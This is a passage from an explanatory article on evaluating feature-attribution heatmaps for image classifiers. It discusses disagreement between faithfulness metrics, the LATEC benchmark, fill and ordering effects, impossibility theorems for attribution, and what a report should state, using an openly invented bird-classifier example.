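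Some of the inconsistency comes from the metric's own random choices. Gevaert and colleagues measured this for sensitivity-n, which hides random sets of pixels, by repeating the test 100 times on the same images. For each image, they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the square of the average score by the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1, and an average of 0.4 gives 16. Hiding random sets of whole regions instead of pixels raised the ratio considerably on ImageNet, so that version is preferable for large photographs.

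### How an average rank hides disagreement

Suppose two faithfulness metrics rank the same five methods as follows:

| Method | First metric | Second metric | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The squared rank differences are 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 14. The Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 14)/(5 × 24) = 0.3. Two random rankings of five methods would agree at least this well about a third of the time. The metrics rank four of the ten pairs of methods in opposite orders.

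The averages in the last column put B first but don't show that the first metric ranked A above B. Method D averages 3, but so would a method that both metrics ranked third, or that one metric ranked first and the other last.

Attribution methods with the same average rank can perform very differently on individual metrics. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, presents LATEC, a large benchmark that tests 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, in 7,560 combinations. On images, Integrated Gradients and LRP Attention, a method for transformers, both have an average faithfulness rank of 7.5 and a median of 6. But the standard deviation of the ranks is 3.8 for Integrated Gradients and 6.0 for LRP Attention, which came first on three of the 11 metrics and sixteenth or last on three others. Integrated Gradients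 ranked twelfth on ROAD and first on deletion, while LRP Attention ranked first on ROAD and sixth on deletion.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks a method received from different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. For faithfulness on images, the ranks were significantly closer in fewer than half of cases on average. The share ranged from none for occlusion to all for Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many starting images.

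They therefore recommend ranking the methods on each metric and reporting the average, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. Their first choice is Expected Gradients, because it did well on both faithfulness and stability. On images, DeepSHAP had a better average rank for faithfulness (4.8 versus 5.9), but Expected Gradients had a better one for stability (4.2 versus 7.7). An evaluator who cares only about faithfulness might reasonably choose another method.

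In LATEC, Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carry over between datasets, while Gevaert and colleagues found large differences. The findings may be compatible, because Gevaert and colleagues included small images of digits and clothing, and their results varied less among the three datasets of large photographs. Neither study used a dataset devoted to bird species or dog breeds.

### When agreement and disagreement mislead

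Metrics can agree because they share a fault. In LATEC, the three measures of a heatmap's complexity agreed better than chance in every case. But Grad-CAM heatmaps scored as more complex than many noisy, scattered ones, which Klein and colleagues consider counter-intuitive. All three measures treat each pixel separately, so a few isolated dots score as less complex than one compact region. Stassin and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between two of the same measures and suggest that computing both may be redundant. This agreement doesn't show that either one measures how easily a person can read the heatmap.

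A correlation between metrics also depends on what researchers compare. Stassin and colleagues compared the average scores of whole methods and found that changing the fill could drastically change how the methods ranked. For pixel flipping, the correlation between some fills was below 0.2, but it stayed above 0.85 for a similar test that removes patches. Gevaert and colleagues instead compared the scores of individual images. On ImageNet, deletion scores with different fills had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87, and they concluded that the fills mostly give redundant information.

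Both results can be true. Suppose method A has deletion scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three photographs with a grey fill, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 with blur. Method B has 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85 with grey, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with blur. For each method, the two fills put the photographs in the same order, so the correlation is 1. But A is better with grey and B with blur. The correlation across images mainly shows which photographs are easy to disrupt, so an evaluator who wants to rank methods should compare their averages.

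The ranking also depends on the order in which pixels are removed. In the CIFAR10 experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, removing the least relevant pixels first roughly reversed the ranking from removing the most relevant first, and the edge detector was among the best. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing these areas with the average colour removes little information. Gevaert and colleagues recommend computing only one of the two orders because the scores were strongly related in their tests. Given the reversal on CIFAR10, it is safer to compute both at least once before dropping one.

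### What the impossibility result rules out

Better metrics cannot help if an attribution method is unable to answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can be unable to answer questions about how the output would respond if a feature changed within a limited range. One such question is whether a slightly brighter throat would raise the score for "Laysan albatross".

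The theorem has three main conditions:

- The attribution method is complete (its attributions add up to the change in output from the fill) and linear. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The fill includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A black fill normally meets this condition.
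- The set of possible classifiers is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this condition.

For example, two classifiers might score a photograph only by the brightness of the throat, which is now 0.6, with a fill value of 0. Both output 0.2 at brightness 0 and 0.8 at brightness 0.6, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both. The first classifier's output rises linearly and reaches 0.9 at brightness 0.7. The second classifier's output peaks at 0.9 when the brightness is 0.5, then falls to 0.7 at brightness 0.7. The same attribution is therefore compatible with opposite answers to the user's question.

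Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of sensitivity and specificity, the probabilities of answering correctly when the true answer is yes and when it is no. Each is the worst case over all the classifiers the user considers possible. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

$$\mathrm{sensitivity} + \mathrm{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

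The theorem describes a worst case, so someone who knows more about how trained networks behave might still do better. The researchers looked for such an advantage by training ten networks per dataset and testing how well each method predicted the output's response to changes in single features. On images, Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing, and so were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. The image experiments tested individual pixels, so they don't show how well a heatmap identifies a whole throat or wing.

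The theorem does not rule out methods or tests designed for a specific task. The plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in one pixel, because a gradient measures that sensitivity. To test a larger change, the evaluator can make it and run the classifier again. In the example, running both classifiers at brightness 0.7 reveals the difference. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated queries once the user has defined the task.

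Deletion tests work the same way. The team with the bird classifier claims that covering the regions Grad-CAM marks lowers the probability more than covering a central blob, and the test measures exactly that. The theorem would be a problem only if someone inferred from a high Integrated Gradients attribution on the throat that brightening the throat would raise the score further. Direct queries also have limits, since there are too many combinations of pixels to try and the altered photographs may be unlike the ones the classifier was trained on.

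Other impossibility results concern correlated features, such as a white throat and a yellow bill that always occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If one network relies more on the throat and an equally accurate one relies more on the bill, faithful rankings for the two networks will differ. The paper's examples include decision-tree ensembles and a linear method, but not image classifiers.

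### What to report

Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the evaluator first choose a control map, then select metrics in a pilot study, and then discard methods whose heatmaps don't change when the weights are reset. The remaining methods have to beat the control by a statistically significant margin before the evaluator compares the best ones in pairs. The evaluator has to repeat the weight-reset test on their own data, because XRAI passed it on MNIST but failed it on other datasets. The pilot should use separate photographs, so that nobody can pick metrics that favour a preferred method.

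Tomsett and colleagues advise using several metrics, but the result should be judged by the one that matches the claim. If the bird team's claim is about deletion, a good rank on insertion cannot make up for a poor rank on deletion. The other metrics show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of test.

The table lists what a report should state, with invented results for the bird classifier:

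| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | ResNet-50 with named ImageNet weights, trained further on CUB; final weights available |
| Target class | Predicted species; probability after softmax; misclassified photographs also reported separately |
| Fill value | Blur, repeated with the dataset's average colour |
| Thresholds | Top tenth of the pixels; smallest difference that counts is 0.05; both fixed in advance |
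| Control maps | Average fall in probability: 0.29 with Grad-CAM, 0.21 with a central blob, 0.15 with random scores |
| Spread across images | Advantage over the blob averages 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.30 and a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.10; Grad-CAM is better on 61% of 1,000 photographs |
| Disagreement between metrics | Grad-CAM ranks second of five methods on deletion and fourth on ROAD; both full rankings included |

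These results would support the team's claim about the bird photographs as a whole. Users could not rely on that claim for any single photograph, though, because the blob does at least as well as Grad-CAM on about two in five of them.
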